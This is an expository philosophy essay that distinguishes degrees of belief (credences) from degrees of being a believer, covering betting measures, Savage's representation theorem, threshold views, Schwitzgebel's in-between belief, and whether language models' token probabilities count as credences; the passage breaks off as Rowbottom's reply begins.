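# Degree of Belief and Degree of Being a Believer: Two Notions Often Confused

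## What are the two kinds of degree, and why are they easy to confuse?

In philosophy, a degree of belief is how confident someone is that a statement is true. A person who thinks it will probably rain has a higher degree of belief in rain than a person who thinks it probably won't. Philosophers also ask the similar-sounding but different question of whether an animal, an infant or a machine has beliefs at all, and whether having beliefs could itself be a matter of degree.

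Suppose Ana is driving to a hardware shop on a Sunday and is 50 percent sure that it is open. She has a toy with her, a box with a screen that shows "50 percent" whenever anybody presses its button. If someone asked Ana whether the shop was open and then pressed the button, her answer would match the number on the screen. Yet Ana is fully a believer. She believes that the shop exists, that today is Sunday and that some shops on that road close on Sundays, and her uncertainty rests on those beliefs. Seeing lights in the window would make her more confident. The box has no view about the shop or anything else, and rewiring it to show "99 percent" would not bring it any closer to having one.

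### The basic terms

Most philosophers describe belief as an attitude to a proposition. A proposition is the content of a statement, which can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" do in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). People can also have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one person hopes that the shop is open and another doubts it. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Philosophers use the word "believe" more broadly than people do in conversation, so it covers dull things nobody stops to think about, such as that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Taking a proposition to be true, with no number attached, is called outright belief.

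A credence, also called a "degree of belief", is a number for how confident a subject is in a proposition, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Ana's credence that the shop is open is 0.5. Philosophers and economists usually tie such numbers to the bets a person would accept. A credence is easy to mistake for a belief about chances. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Are language models rational?* that believing with 99 percent credence that Paris is in France is not the same as believing that the chance that Paris is in France is 99 percent. The first is a very strong belief about Paris, while the second is a belief about a probability, and an odd one, since whether Paris is in France is not a matter of chance.

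The other kind of degree has to do with vague words. Suppose it is closing time at the shop, the shutter is halfway down, and the owner is serving one last customer. Someone standing in the doorway can see all this and still have no clear answer to whether the shop is open. This is a borderline case, meaning one to which a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the other facts. Ana, out on the road, lacks a fact that a phone call would supply, but a call wouldn't help the person in the doorway. "Believes" may be vague in the way "open" is. If so, a creature can be a borderline case of a believer, and an ordinary adult can be a borderline case of believing some particular thing.

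### Four questions

A percentage, or a word like "half", might therefore be the answer to any of four questions about belief. In the table, S stands for the person or thing under discussion, and p for a proposition.

| Question | What the answer gives | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| How confident is S in p? | A credence | Ana is 50 percent sure that the shop is open. |
| How far does S count as believing p? | How close S is to believing that one proposition | Tom says the cutlery is in the new drawer, yet keeps opening the old one. |
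| How far is S a believer at all? | A degree of being a believer | A newborn baby may have less of what it takes to have beliefs than a ten-year-old. |
| How confident are we that S is a believer? | An observer's credence | A diner wonders whether the lobster in the tank believes anything. |

Of the four answers about Ana, only her credence that the shop is open is a half. On the ordinary use of "believe", she is undecided about whether it is open, which is different from half believing it. She is fully a believer, and anyone who has met her is practically certain of that.

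In the lobster example, unlike the others, the number describes the diner's state of mind. A diner can be 50 percent sure that lobsters have beliefs whether the lobster is a complete believer, a borderline case, or not a believer at all.

### How English runs them together

The sentence "the dog sort of believes the ball is behind the sofa" could mean several things. It might mean that the dog is not very confident about where the ball is. It might mean that the dog's behaviour is mixed, so that it noses behind the sofa but also keeps watching its owner's hands. It might mean that dogs only partly have what it takes to believe things. Or the speaker might be hedging because they are unsure whether dogs have beliefs. The grammar of the sentence doesn't determine which reading is meant.

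The phrase "half believes" is also ambiguous. In his lecture *Half-Belief*, in the Gifford Archives, the philosopher H. H. Price first distinguished half-belief from two things that people confuse with it. One is believing part of a long story and rejecting the rest, which is a matter of how many propositions a person accepts. The other is believing something mildly, as when someone thinks, without being sure, that a letter will come by tomorrow's post. Price found nothing "half-ish" about mild belief, because it stays the same all day unless the evidence changes. Half-belief comes and goes even when the evidence stays the same. Price's examples include a person who steps off the pavement to avoid walking under a ladder but goes straight under it when there is a train to catch, and a man who is religious mainly on Sundays. In church this man assents inwardly and feels what a believer feels,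 and Price remarked that these may well be symptoms of a strong belief. Calling him "50 percent confident" would misdescribe him both on Sundays and during the week.

"Sort of believes" can also point to a gap in understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, speaking to Big Think, imagined a five-year-old who says "Daddy is a doctor". The child may know nothing about licences or medical training, and may have only a dim idea of what a father is. Dennett concluded that belief comes in degrees because comprehension does. He added that conviction also comes in degrees, but that the child doesn't lack conviction. Robert Stalnaker, who discussed an earlier version of the example, thought that at some point on the way to adult understanding, such a child is best described as half believing the proposition.

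Many philosophers add to the confusion by using "partial belief" as a synonym for credence. On that usage, a person who is 99 percent sure of something has a partial belief in it, although nobody would ordinarily call that belief partial. The everyday phrase "I believe" can also mislead. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that it can signal either a faith-like conviction or that the speaker is not certain ("I believe it's on the left").

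Philosophers disagree about which sentences about degrees of belief are good English. Moon (2017), in *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees*, contrasts two views. Scott Sturgeon accepts "John believes that P but not fully" and takes such sentences as a sign that believing is gradable. P. M. S. Hacker, writing a few years earlier, held that one person cannot believe a thing more than another does, only be more certain of it. Moon sides with Hacker. We say that people have much or little confidence that it will rain, but not that they have "much belief" that it will. Moon suggests that Sturgeon's sentence sounds acceptable only because listeners take it to mean that John believes P without being certain of it, much as "very pregnant" describes how far along a pregnancy is. Moon admits that this will not persuade anyone to whom the sentences sound different. Wolfgang Schwarz gives a reason not to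 rely on such evidence in either direction, which is that the state we call "belief" may be graded even if the word or concept is not.

"Strongly believes" can also refer to firmness, which is how hard it would be to make someone give up a belief. Moon describes a man who has read, in a scripture he considers infallible, that it will rain on 1 January 3000. He is only moderately confident that it will, since he may have misread the text. But a vision has persuaded him to disregard all future evidence on the matter, so almost nothing could make him give up the belief. His belief is extremely firm even though his confidence is moderate.

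According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical phrase "degree of belief" may be misleading, because confidence, betting behaviour and belief are not related in any simple way. A woman with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, yet some people find it natural to say that she does not believe it will lose and treats the question as open. She believes outright that her son is at school, but with a lower credence, since children are sometimes sent home ill. If both descriptions are right, she has a higher "degree of belief" in something she does not believe than in something she does. Not everybody shares the intuition about the ticket. Still, people can agree on her credence and disagree about whether she believes the ticket will lose, so her credence alone does not settle the question.

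### Three accounts of what a belief is

Whether the lobster or the box has beliefs depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have offered several accounts, and three of them treat halfway cases quite differently.

On a representational account, to believe a proposition is to have a representation of it stored in the mind in the way characteristic of belief, and available for drawing inferences and working out how to get what one wants. For example, somebody might read that garden snails are hermaphrodites, not think about it for days, and then mention it during a video about molluscs. This account suggests that someone either believes a given proposition or doesn't, but it is less definite about which creatures can have beliefs at all. Fred Dretske held that having beliefs takes an integrated set of representations acquired partly by learning, so he did not count bacteria that steer by internal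 magnets as full-fledged believers. He thought the question of exactly how rich the set must be was a dispute about where to draw the boundary of a term, not about any deep fact.

A dispositional account instead defines belief by what someone is prone to do, think and feel. On this account, believing that the shop is open consists in being disposed to say so when asked, to set off without phoning, to feel surprise at a locked door, and so on. What goes on inside the head matters only so far as it supports this pattern. A person can have some of these dispositions and lack others, so the account easily allows for halfway cases. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, counts this in the account's favour, and calls a case "in-between" when it is not quite right either to say that the person has the belief or to deny it.

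Interpretationist accounts, of which Dennett's is the best known, start from an observer trying to predict behaviour. The observer can use physics to predict a diver's path through the air, and knowledge of what hearts are for to predict a jogger's rising pulse. But to make sense of a woman boarding up her windows and stocking up on food, it is far simpler to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe. For Dennett, a system has beliefs when its behaviour is hard to predict in the first two ways but follows a pattern that attributing beliefs and desires captures simply and fairly accurately. He acknowledged that a sophisticated enough chess-playing machine would then have beliefs. Ana's box would not, because anyone who knows how it works can already predict everything it does. Predictions based on beliefs and desires can succeed more or less well, so an interpretationist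 might naturally say that their success determines how much of a believer a system is.

### Why language models make the confusion tempting

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, compute many numbers that look like credences. A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes a token probability for every token in its vocabulary, which estimates how likely that token is to come next. The software then selects one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) give the example of the input "Who directed Fight Club?", for which the software may select "David" and then "Fincher". As Hofweber and colleagues observe, these probabilities attach to tokens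 and not to propositions, and they concern what is likely to appear in a text. "David" cannot be true or false, so a probability of 0.9 on "David" is not itself 90 percent confidence about who directed the film. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers from 0 to 1, and token probabilities occur inside a system that answers questions in fluent English. Some rule might convert token probabilities into credences, but somebody would have to state and defend it, and the result would measure the model's confidence only if the model has beliefs at all.

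Researchers already use the vocabulary of belief for these systems. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) calculate a model's "belief probability" for a statement. They train a classifier on the model's internal activity to sort statements into true, false and neither, and they interpret the label "true" as belief. Their method assumes this interpretation, so a high belief probability is not evidence that the model is a believer. They also measure stability, which is also graded. It is the share of the other statements the model does not reject that leave its support for a given statement above a threshold. Stability is more like the firmness of Moon's rain-believer than his confidence.

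Keeling and Street find that research on evaluating language models often attributes credences to them, and argue that the researchers generally mean this literally. They think such credences plausibly exist, though the evidence was inconclusive when they wrote. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes a less generous view. It argues that because training consists entirely of predicting tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. On that view, a probability of 0.9 on "David" might express a real credence, but it would be about text and have no bearing on who directed anything.

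Because experts disagree this much, an onlooker may reasonably be unsure whether language models believe anything. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, begin from "significant uncertainty" about whether notions like belief usefully describe the models' behaviour. This uncertainty is the researchers' own, and better experiments could remove it entirely without changing any credences the model may have.

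## What does a credence measure, and what does having one require?

Ana's credence that the hardware shop is open is 0.5, and that number has to measure something about her. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who worked out much of the modern theory of credence in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", rejected the idea that it measures the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Ana has no feeling of conviction that the road continues round the next bend, yet she stakes her life on it when she drives at forty miles an hour. If credence were strength of feeling, she might well be less confident about the road than about an exciting rumour about her neighbours.

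Ramsey instead explained degree of belief in terms of action. Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence* quotes him as saying that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Bets are convenient actions to study because they have prices.

### Measuring credence with a bet

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Her credences in the two possibilities add up to 1, so they must be 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose a ticket costs x dollars and pays $1 if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. By her own estimate, she has a 0.75 chance of gaining 1 − x and a 0.25 chance of losing x. Her expected gain is 0.75(1 − x) − 0.25x, which simplifies to 0.75 − x. That is positive below 75 cents and negative above it, so 75 cents is the most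 she should pay. Someone who didn't know her credence could infer it from that price. By the same reasoning, Ana would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket on the hardware shop.

Betting also gives a reason why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ana would pay 60 cents for a ticket on the shop's being open and another 60 cents for a ticket on its being closed. If she bought both, she would pay $1.20 and get back exactly $1, whether the shop was open or closed. Early theorists defined credences as obeying these laws. According to Jackson, most philosophers now think that real people's credences can be vague, messy and incoherent, and that the laws describe what rational credences would be like.

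The method can't measure everyone's credences. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* (2020), Williamson mentions someone who refuses every bet on religious grounds, perhaps because of a high credence that gamblers go to hell. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest but has no preferences, and so no reason to take one side of a bet over the other. These cases refute Bruno de Finetti's view that a credence is nothing more than a readiness to bet. They do less damage to the idea that bets merely measure credence, since a measure can be useful without working in every case. The religious objector still acts on her credences when she decides whether to carry an umbrella. The monk is a harder case because he has no preferences, so an onlooker has no choices from which to infer his credences. Elliott defends the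 link between credence and preference in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019), but acknowledges that many philosophers now dismiss it out of hand.

### Savage's theorem and what it leaves open

The price someone will pay for a ticket depends on how much she cares about a dollar as well as on her credence. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage showed how to separate the two by considering a person's preferences as a whole. The basic idea is to hold the prize fixed. Suppose the restaurant-goer can choose between a prize if the restaurant is open and the same prize if at least one of two fair coins lands heads. How much she wants the prize makes no difference to this choice. If she doesn't mind which offer she gets, she must think the two events equally likely, so her credence that the restaurant is open is 0.75, the chance of at least one head. With more coins, her credence could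 be measured as precisely as we liked.

Savage's theorem applies to a person whose preferences meet certain conditions. She can rank any two options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. When she compares two options, she ignores any circumstances in which both would turn out the same. Savage proved that if her preferences meet these conditions and some more technical ones, then some credence function, which assigns probabilities to events, and some utility function, which assigns values to outcomes, together fit them. This means she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Only one credence function fits her preferences. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

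Results of this kind are called representation theorems. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott 2024) explains the general idea with the example of weight. Elliott can truly say that he gained two pounds, even though weights are not themselves numbers, because relations between numbers mirror relations between weights. Philosophers disagree about what credences mirror. If they mirrored only the order of someone's confidence in different propositions, then a person with credences of 0.9 in rain, 0.5 in heads and 0.1 in no rain would be in the same state as someone with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. But the first would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and the second only 60. Elliott prefers to explain credences through choice largely because standard theories of rational belief and decision rely on differences like this one.

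Even so, fitting someone's choices with a credence function doesn't prove that she has those credences. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that people maximise expected utility. For example, if we multiply each of the restaurant-goer's credences by nine and add one, "open" scores 7.75 and "closed" scores 3.25. These scores aren't probabilities, because they add up to 11 while certainty scores only 10. Yet if we pair them with a decision rule that undoes the rescaling, they predict every choice she makes. A natural response is that the scores and the credences are the same description in different units. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott looks for a test of when two representations are different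 ways of saying the same thing.

Other objections don't depend on a choice of units. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that philosophers have used representation theorems both to say what degrees of belief are and to justify rules of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Inferring their credences from that choice might suggest that they think cockroaches are dangerous. Few real people, moreover, have preferences as orderly as the theorem requires. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of these probabilities with one on which they express a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

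What it takes to have a credence depends on which view of credences is right. If credences only describe orderly choices, a simple program that bets in an orderly way has them, whatever else it lacks. If they are mental states that help produce choices, the program needs something that plays that role. Ana's toy box has no credences on either view, since it doesn't choose anything and the "50 percent" on its screen doesn't guide any action of its own.

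### Confidence and resistance to evidence

Suppose Bea and Carl are about to watch someone toss a coin that may be biased. Bea knows nothing about the coin and spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias, from a coin that never lands heads to one that always does. Carl has seen many coins from the same mint and is nearly sure this one is close to fair. Both have a credence of 0.5 that the first toss will land heads, and each would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it does.

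When the coin lands heads, Bea's credence that the next toss will land heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while Carl's rises from 1/2 to only about 0.5005. Statisticians describe opinions like theirs with beta distributions, which have two parameters, a and b. Someone whose opinion about the bias is Beta(a, b) has a credence of a/(a + b) in heads. Each head she sees adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. Bea's even spread is Beta(1, 1), so one head changes it to Beta(2, 1). Carl's opinion is Beta(500, 500), so one head changes it to Beta(501, 500), which gives him a credence of 501/1001. He would need to see 500 heads in a row to reach the credence that Bea has after one.

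So credence doesn't measure resistance to new evidence, and a credence of 0.5 can be easy to change or very stable. But the difference between Bea and Carl shows up in their other credences. Before any tosses, Bea's credence that the first two will both land heads is 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.33, while Carl's is about 0.25. She would pay 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if both land heads, and he would pay 25.

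Some philosophers have tried to explain strength of belief as resistance to change. Gilbert Harman once guessed that believing one thing more strongly than another might just be finding it harder to give up. Richard Holton replied with the example of a man who has always thought Brutus honourable and then hears rumours. The man goes on believing it, but he is already less confident, so he stops trusting Brutus with secrets. How easily he might change his mind later can't explain his new caution, because he would stop trusting Brutus with secrets even if he knew that he would never hear another word on the subject.

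### Belief as high credence

Even if credences are real, it is not obvious how they relate to outright belief. Many philosophers think that believing something just is having a high enough credence in it. Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, borrow Mark Kaplan's analogy for this view. To be a millionaire is to have enough money, and to believe that the shop is open is to have enough confidence that it is. Someone with half a million dollars has a definite amount of money, but not enough to be a millionaire. In the same way, Ana has a definite credence of 0.5 that the shop is open, but it is too low for belief. Her credence that the shop is closed is also 0.5, so she believes neither and is suspending judgement.

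Defenders disagree about where to put the threshold. According to Jackson, Daniel Greco and Dylan Dodd put it at 1, Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson put it at a fixed point below 1, and Brian Weatherson and Michael Pace let it vary with the context or the stakes. Matthew Lee makes the threshold vague. A threshold barely above a half would be too low for some cases. In *Precise Credences*, Titelbaum is more confident than not that he will go to his office tomorrow, but it is summer and he may not bother, so he says he doesn't yet believe he will.

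Suppose a woman believes outright that her son is at school but treats whether her lottery ticket will lose as an open question. Her credence that the ticket will lose is higher than her credence that her son is at school, so no fixed threshold can count her as believing the claim about her son but not the one about the ticket. A threshold can also produce inconsistent beliefs. If a lottery has 10,000 tickets and the threshold is 0.99, someone who knows the odds would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one of them will win. These beliefs can't all be true, although each of the person's credences is reasonable.

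Williamson uses a lottery to argue that high credence is never enough for belief. His character Lottie knows that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but she cautiously avoids forming a belief about whether it will lose. The ticket wins. Williamson says that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, but would have been if she had believed that it would lose. A defender of the threshold could answer that Lottie did believe it, and was blamelessly wrong. The disagreement depends on whether anybody can be as certain as Lottie is while holding back from belief, and Williamson thinks this happens in ordinary life. A juror, for example, may grow increasingly confident that the accused is guilty, yet hold off believing it until she has heard the closing arguments.

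Raising the threshold to 1 doesn't help, in Williamson's view. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed infinitely many times. The probability of at least one tail is 1, and the probability of heads every time is 0. But every other exact sequence of heads and tails also has probability 0, and one of the sequences will occur. Someone who ruled out everything with probability 0 would rule out every possible result. So it makes sense to have a credence of 1 in at least one tail without believing outright that there will be one.

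John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre have defended a much weaker notion of belief. If someone asks a football fan "Who do you believe will win the league?", she can name the most likely team, even if she thinks it will probably not win. On their account, Lottie plainly believes that her ticket will lose. Williamson replies that "believe" has a weak sense in some conversations and a stronger one in others. He also doubts that the weak sense picks out anything very important. If someone's credence in rain goes from 49 to 51 percent, she still has to plan for both kinds of weather.

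For Williamson, outright belief is a disposition to rely on a proposition as a premise in deciding what to do. This disposition also comes in degrees, because people may rely on something when little is at stake but not when a lot is. These degrees are different from credences. Lottie has a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose, but she may be entirely unwilling to rely on its losing. She relies instead on the proposition that its chance of losing is 0.9999.

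### Credence as a kind of belief

Moon and Jackson defend the opposite reduction, in which belief is basic and a credence is a belief about how likely something is. On this view, to have a credence of 0.6 in rain is to believe that rain is 0.6 likely, and to have a low credence in rain is to believe that rain is unlikely. Believing that it might rain amounts to having some credence above zero. The number is part of what the person believes, and the attitude is ordinary belief. Ana's credence of 0.5 is therefore a complete belief that the shop is 50 percent likely to be open. Only one of the two holds this view, but both think that philosophers have dismissed it too quickly.

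This view depends on what "likely" means. David Christensen gave the example of someone who is 0.4 confident that a student called Jocko cheated on a test. If "likely" refers to her own confidence, her credence becomes a belief about her credences, when it ought to be about Jocko. If it refers to frequencies, she must be thinking of some group of students, four in ten of whom cheated, and she may not be. Moon and Jackson reply that "likely" has another ordinary sense. Before doing the calculation, a man called Fred might say that it is very unlikely, but possible, that 567 × 123 = 69,741. After doing it, he would say that it is very likely. The equation was true all along and involves no frequency. The change was in how well Fred's information supported it.

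Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, call this evidential probability. In one of their examples, someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to toss a double-headed or a double-tailed coin next. Once the choice is made, the objective chance that the next toss lands heads is 0 or 1, but if nobody has told us the result, the probability on our evidence is one half. Buchanan and Dogramaci take being 99 percent confident about Paris to be a belief about evidential probability, so they can still distinguish it, as Hofweber and colleagues did, from a belief about objective chance.

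Their version also needs an account of how people with different evidence can disagree. If Lee says that rain is likely on her evidence, and a friend says that it is unlikely on his, both could be right, and they would not be disagreeing. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that each person should judge claims about likelihood, including other people's claims and their own past ones, by the evidence they have now. So Lee and her friend should each count the other's claim as false. Whether this captures real disagreement or only explains why they keep arguing depends on how far one accepts that a claim's truth can vary with who assesses it.

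For animals and infants, the most important consequence is that a credence would then require a thought about likelihood. A dog that hesitates between two doors seems unsure, but it may have no concept of probability. Keith Frankish raised this as an objection. Moon and Jackson's requirement is fairly easy to meet, since a young child can believe that Sally is probably at the shops and might be at home. Still, a creature with no idea of "might" or "probably" would have no credences on their view, however uncertain its behaviour looked.

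### Two attitudes, or no credences at all

In her own work, Jackson treats belief and credence as two separate attitudes, neither of which reduces to the other. She writes in *Belief and Credence* that even a credence of 0.99 in rain leaves open the possibility that it isn't raining in a way that believing it is raining does not. Moon and Jackson illustrate the idea with a colleague, Rachel, whose coat is hanging in the office. If a friend casually asks whether Rachel is in today, it is natural simply to believe that she is and say so. If the police need a list of everyone who was in the building at the time of a murder, a careful witness relies on her credence instead and says that she is fairly confident but saw only the coat. On this view, Ana's 0.5 is a complete attitude of its own kind, and a creature could have it without any thought about probability. The drawback is that the mind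 is more complicated, with two systems for keeping track of the same facts, and we need some account of how they stay coordinated.

Holton doubts that people have credences. Keeping track of a number for every proposition, and revising all the numbers whenever evidence arrives, would be far beyond human memory. He thinks people instead treat some possibilities as live and ignore the rest. Someone believes outright that the shop is open if she treats its being open as a live possibility, but not its being closed. She partially believes it if she treats both as live, and then she plans for both. This partial belief doesn't come with a number. When Ana says "50 percent", Holton would say she is expressing an outright belief about a probability.

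Part of Holton's evidence is a survey in which experienced doctors had to work out how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. Fewer than one in ten got the answer right when the problem gave the relevant facts as probabilities, compared with about half when it gave the same facts as numbers of women. Holton argues that if people reasoned with credences, the probability version should have been easier, because it supplied the credences the calculation needs. The doctors seemed instead to be doing arithmetic with what they believed. This is good evidence about how people solve word problems, but weaker evidence about whether their confidence varies by degrees when nobody gives them figures.

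Williamson has a related doubt. Someone who believes that the hardware shop or the garden centre is open, and then learns that the hardware shop is closed, can conclude that the garden centre is open. Credences don't allow such a simple step. If she is 80 percent confident that at least one is open, and equally confident that the hardware shop is closed, her credence that the garden centre is open could be anything from 60 to 80 percent. He also suspects that asking people to price strange bets may create the numbers it is supposed to reveal. One check would be whether the numbers stay roughly the same when the bets come in a different order.

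### Having no credence

A person can have no view about something without having a credence of 0.5 in it. Ana has never wondered what letter the shop owner's middle name begins with. If having no view meant having a credence of 0.5, she would have a credence of 0.5 in each of the 26 letters, and these would add up to 13, when they should add up to no more than 1. A credence of 0.5 in "the shop is open", by contrast, commits her to being just as confident that it is closed, preferring a ticket that pays if it is open to one that pays the same amount if two coins both land heads, and becoming more confident that it is open if she sees lights in the window.

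People can also lack a precise credence in something they have thought about. Buchanan and Dogramaci's example is whether it will be raining in Paris in exactly 100 years. A person might have no precise credence that it will, and her evidence might not support one. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga quotes James Joyce, who holds that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous in a balanced way, the right response is to assign no precise probabilities, rather than equal ones. Joyce represents such a state with a family of credence functions, one of which might give rain 0.2 and another 0.7.

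Elga thinks that rational credences should be precise, and a pair of bets shows why one might agree. The first bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a precise credence in rain will want at least one of them, because the first is worth taking at any credence above 0.4 and the second at any credence below 0.6. A person whose credences range from 0.2 to 0.7 could find grounds for refusing each bet in turn, and so miss the guaranteed $5. This argument is about how rational people ought to be, so it doesn't show that everybody has a precise credence in everything, and it gives no reason to suppose that someone without one actually has 0.5.

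Lacking a credence in one proposition also doesn't make someone less of a believer. Ana has never considered the owner's middle name, so she has no credence about it, but she is still a complete believer. The box has no credence about it either, but only because it has no credences at all.

### When a credence makes belief borderline

There is one way a credence could make it unclear whether someone believes something. Suppose belief is credence above a threshold, and the threshold is vague, as Lee holds. Perhaps 0.97 is clearly enough and 0.85 clearly isn't, with no exact point between them at which belief begins. Ana turns into the shop's road, sees a light on and a van at the side door, and her credence that the shop is open rises to 0.92. She may now be a borderline case of someone who believes it is open. Knowing her exact credence would not settle whether she believes it, because it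 is unclear how much confidence belief requires.

Her earlier credence of 0.5 was well below the threshold, so she clearly didn't believe that the shop was open. A credence of 0.5 would be borderline only if the threshold were close to a half, as it might be in conversations where "believe" has a weak sense. If belief isn't high credence at all, as Williamson and Jackson hold, then having a credence near some threshold doesn't make someone a borderline believer. Belief might still have other kinds of borderline case, such as Tom, who keeps opening the old cutlery drawer.

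Ana is fully a believer throughout the drive. When her credence in one proposition is 0.92, it is unclear whether she believes it, but she still believes that it is Sunday, that the van is white and that the shop sells paint. Similarly, someone whose savings make her borderline rich definitely has money.

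## Can halfway belief be explained as middling confidence?

Tom says that the cutlery is in the new drawer, and would bet a good deal of money on it, but he keeps opening the old one. Although half of what he does fits one drawer and half fits the other, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it would be a mistake to sum him up with a credence somewhere in the middle. Another philosopher, Darrell Rowbottom, thinks that credences can explain cases like Tom's. The two disagree about how to describe someone's attitude to a single proposition, and neither doubts that people like Tom are believers.

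### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

Schwitzgebel compares having a belief to having a personality trait. A hot-tempered person snaps at small provocations and cools off slowly after a fight, and being hot-tempered is just fitting this pattern well enough. Similarly, someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge will offer some to a thirsty guest and conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of actions, feelings and inferences a dispositional stereotype. To believe a proposition is to match its stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects".

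No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Roughly, the more of them a person has, and the more central they are to the cluster, the more appropriate it is to say that she has the belief. Some failures to show these dispositions don't count against her having it. Joe may know there is beer in his fridge but not tell a guest because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions. He doubts that anyone could write down a complete rule for them, but the failures he excuses are usually confined to special circumstances, and Joe behaves as a believer normally would once the guest has gone home.

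### Geraldine and Ellen

Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She criticises a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has the same problem. When her husband worries about Adam's behaviour, she defends Adam and means it. But when Adam comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and if she accuses him of smoking, she sees through his denials. She would tell her therapist in one mood that he smokes, then sincerely take it back in another.

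Ellen studied Spanish for four years at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she has come across words like "anarquista", which is masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she uses them correctly. She would reject the rule if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to predict which side she would take in a debate about it, but it is better not to if we want to predict whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation.

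Schwitzgebel counts both women as in-between cases. Knowing everything about how Geraldine tends to act, feel and reason would not settle whether she believes that Adam smokes, so he doesn't mean that the women's real beliefs are hidden from us.

He also argues that a credence such as 0.6 would misdescribe Geraldine and Ellen. Someone who is unsure how a die will land is unsure whenever the question comes up, whereas Geraldine and Ellen tend to be quite confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others.

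Suppose a neighbour once smelled something odd on Adam's jacket and has a credence of 0.4 that he smokes. At lunch or at two in the morning, she would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he does, and she wouldn't be astonished to learn that he does or that he doesn't. Suppose Geraldine would pay 5 cents at lunch and 95 cents at two in the morning. If she spends eleven of her eighteen waking hours in the first frame of mind and seven in the second, her average credence is (11 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.95)/18, which is also 0.4. But she wouldn't pay 40 cents at any hour of the day, so the average describes her confidence badly, although it describes the neighbour's well.

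Schwitzgebel still uses credences, but he treats low confidence as one of several ways to fall short of a stereotype. If Joe's credence that there is beer on the shelf is 0.75, he will tell his guest that he had better check, and he won't be very surprised to find none. Forgetting tends to look different. When Schwitzgebel was forgetting the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley, he could recall it with a prompt but not without one. A person in that position may be very confident of the number when given the right prompt and have no idea without it, so it is wrong to describe the forgetting as a smooth decline in confidence.

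A person can also hold back from belief despite a very high credence, as Lottie did with her lottery ticket. Ganson, in *Great Expectations*, imagines a detective who knows that exactly one of 10,000 people in a cruise ship's ballroom committed a murder. The suspects are Joe the plumber, a chef and 9,998 lawyers. At first the detective suspects everyone equally, so his credence that the culprit is Joe or a lawyer is 0.9999. He still won't conclude from this that the chef is innocent, because the same reasoning would clear everyone in the room. Then he finds bloodstained plumbing tools in a chamber that is hard for anyone but a plumber to reach, and harder for the lawyers than for the chef. His credence that Joe did it rises to 0.999, and his credence that the chef did it rises from 0.0001 to 0.0009. His credence that it was Joe or a lawyer has fallen to 0.9991, yet he now believes it outright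 and sends the chef home. Ganson concludes that people need enough confidence to have the dispositions of belief, but that confidence alone isn't sufficient.

### Rowbottom's reply

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, did not object in principle to in-between believing. He argued that Schwitzgebel had given no convincing example of it, and that credences could account for it if it exists. He concentrated on three cases from an earlier article by Schwitzgebel, and added in a note that his criticism applies equally to the later cases, which include Ellen and Geraldine.

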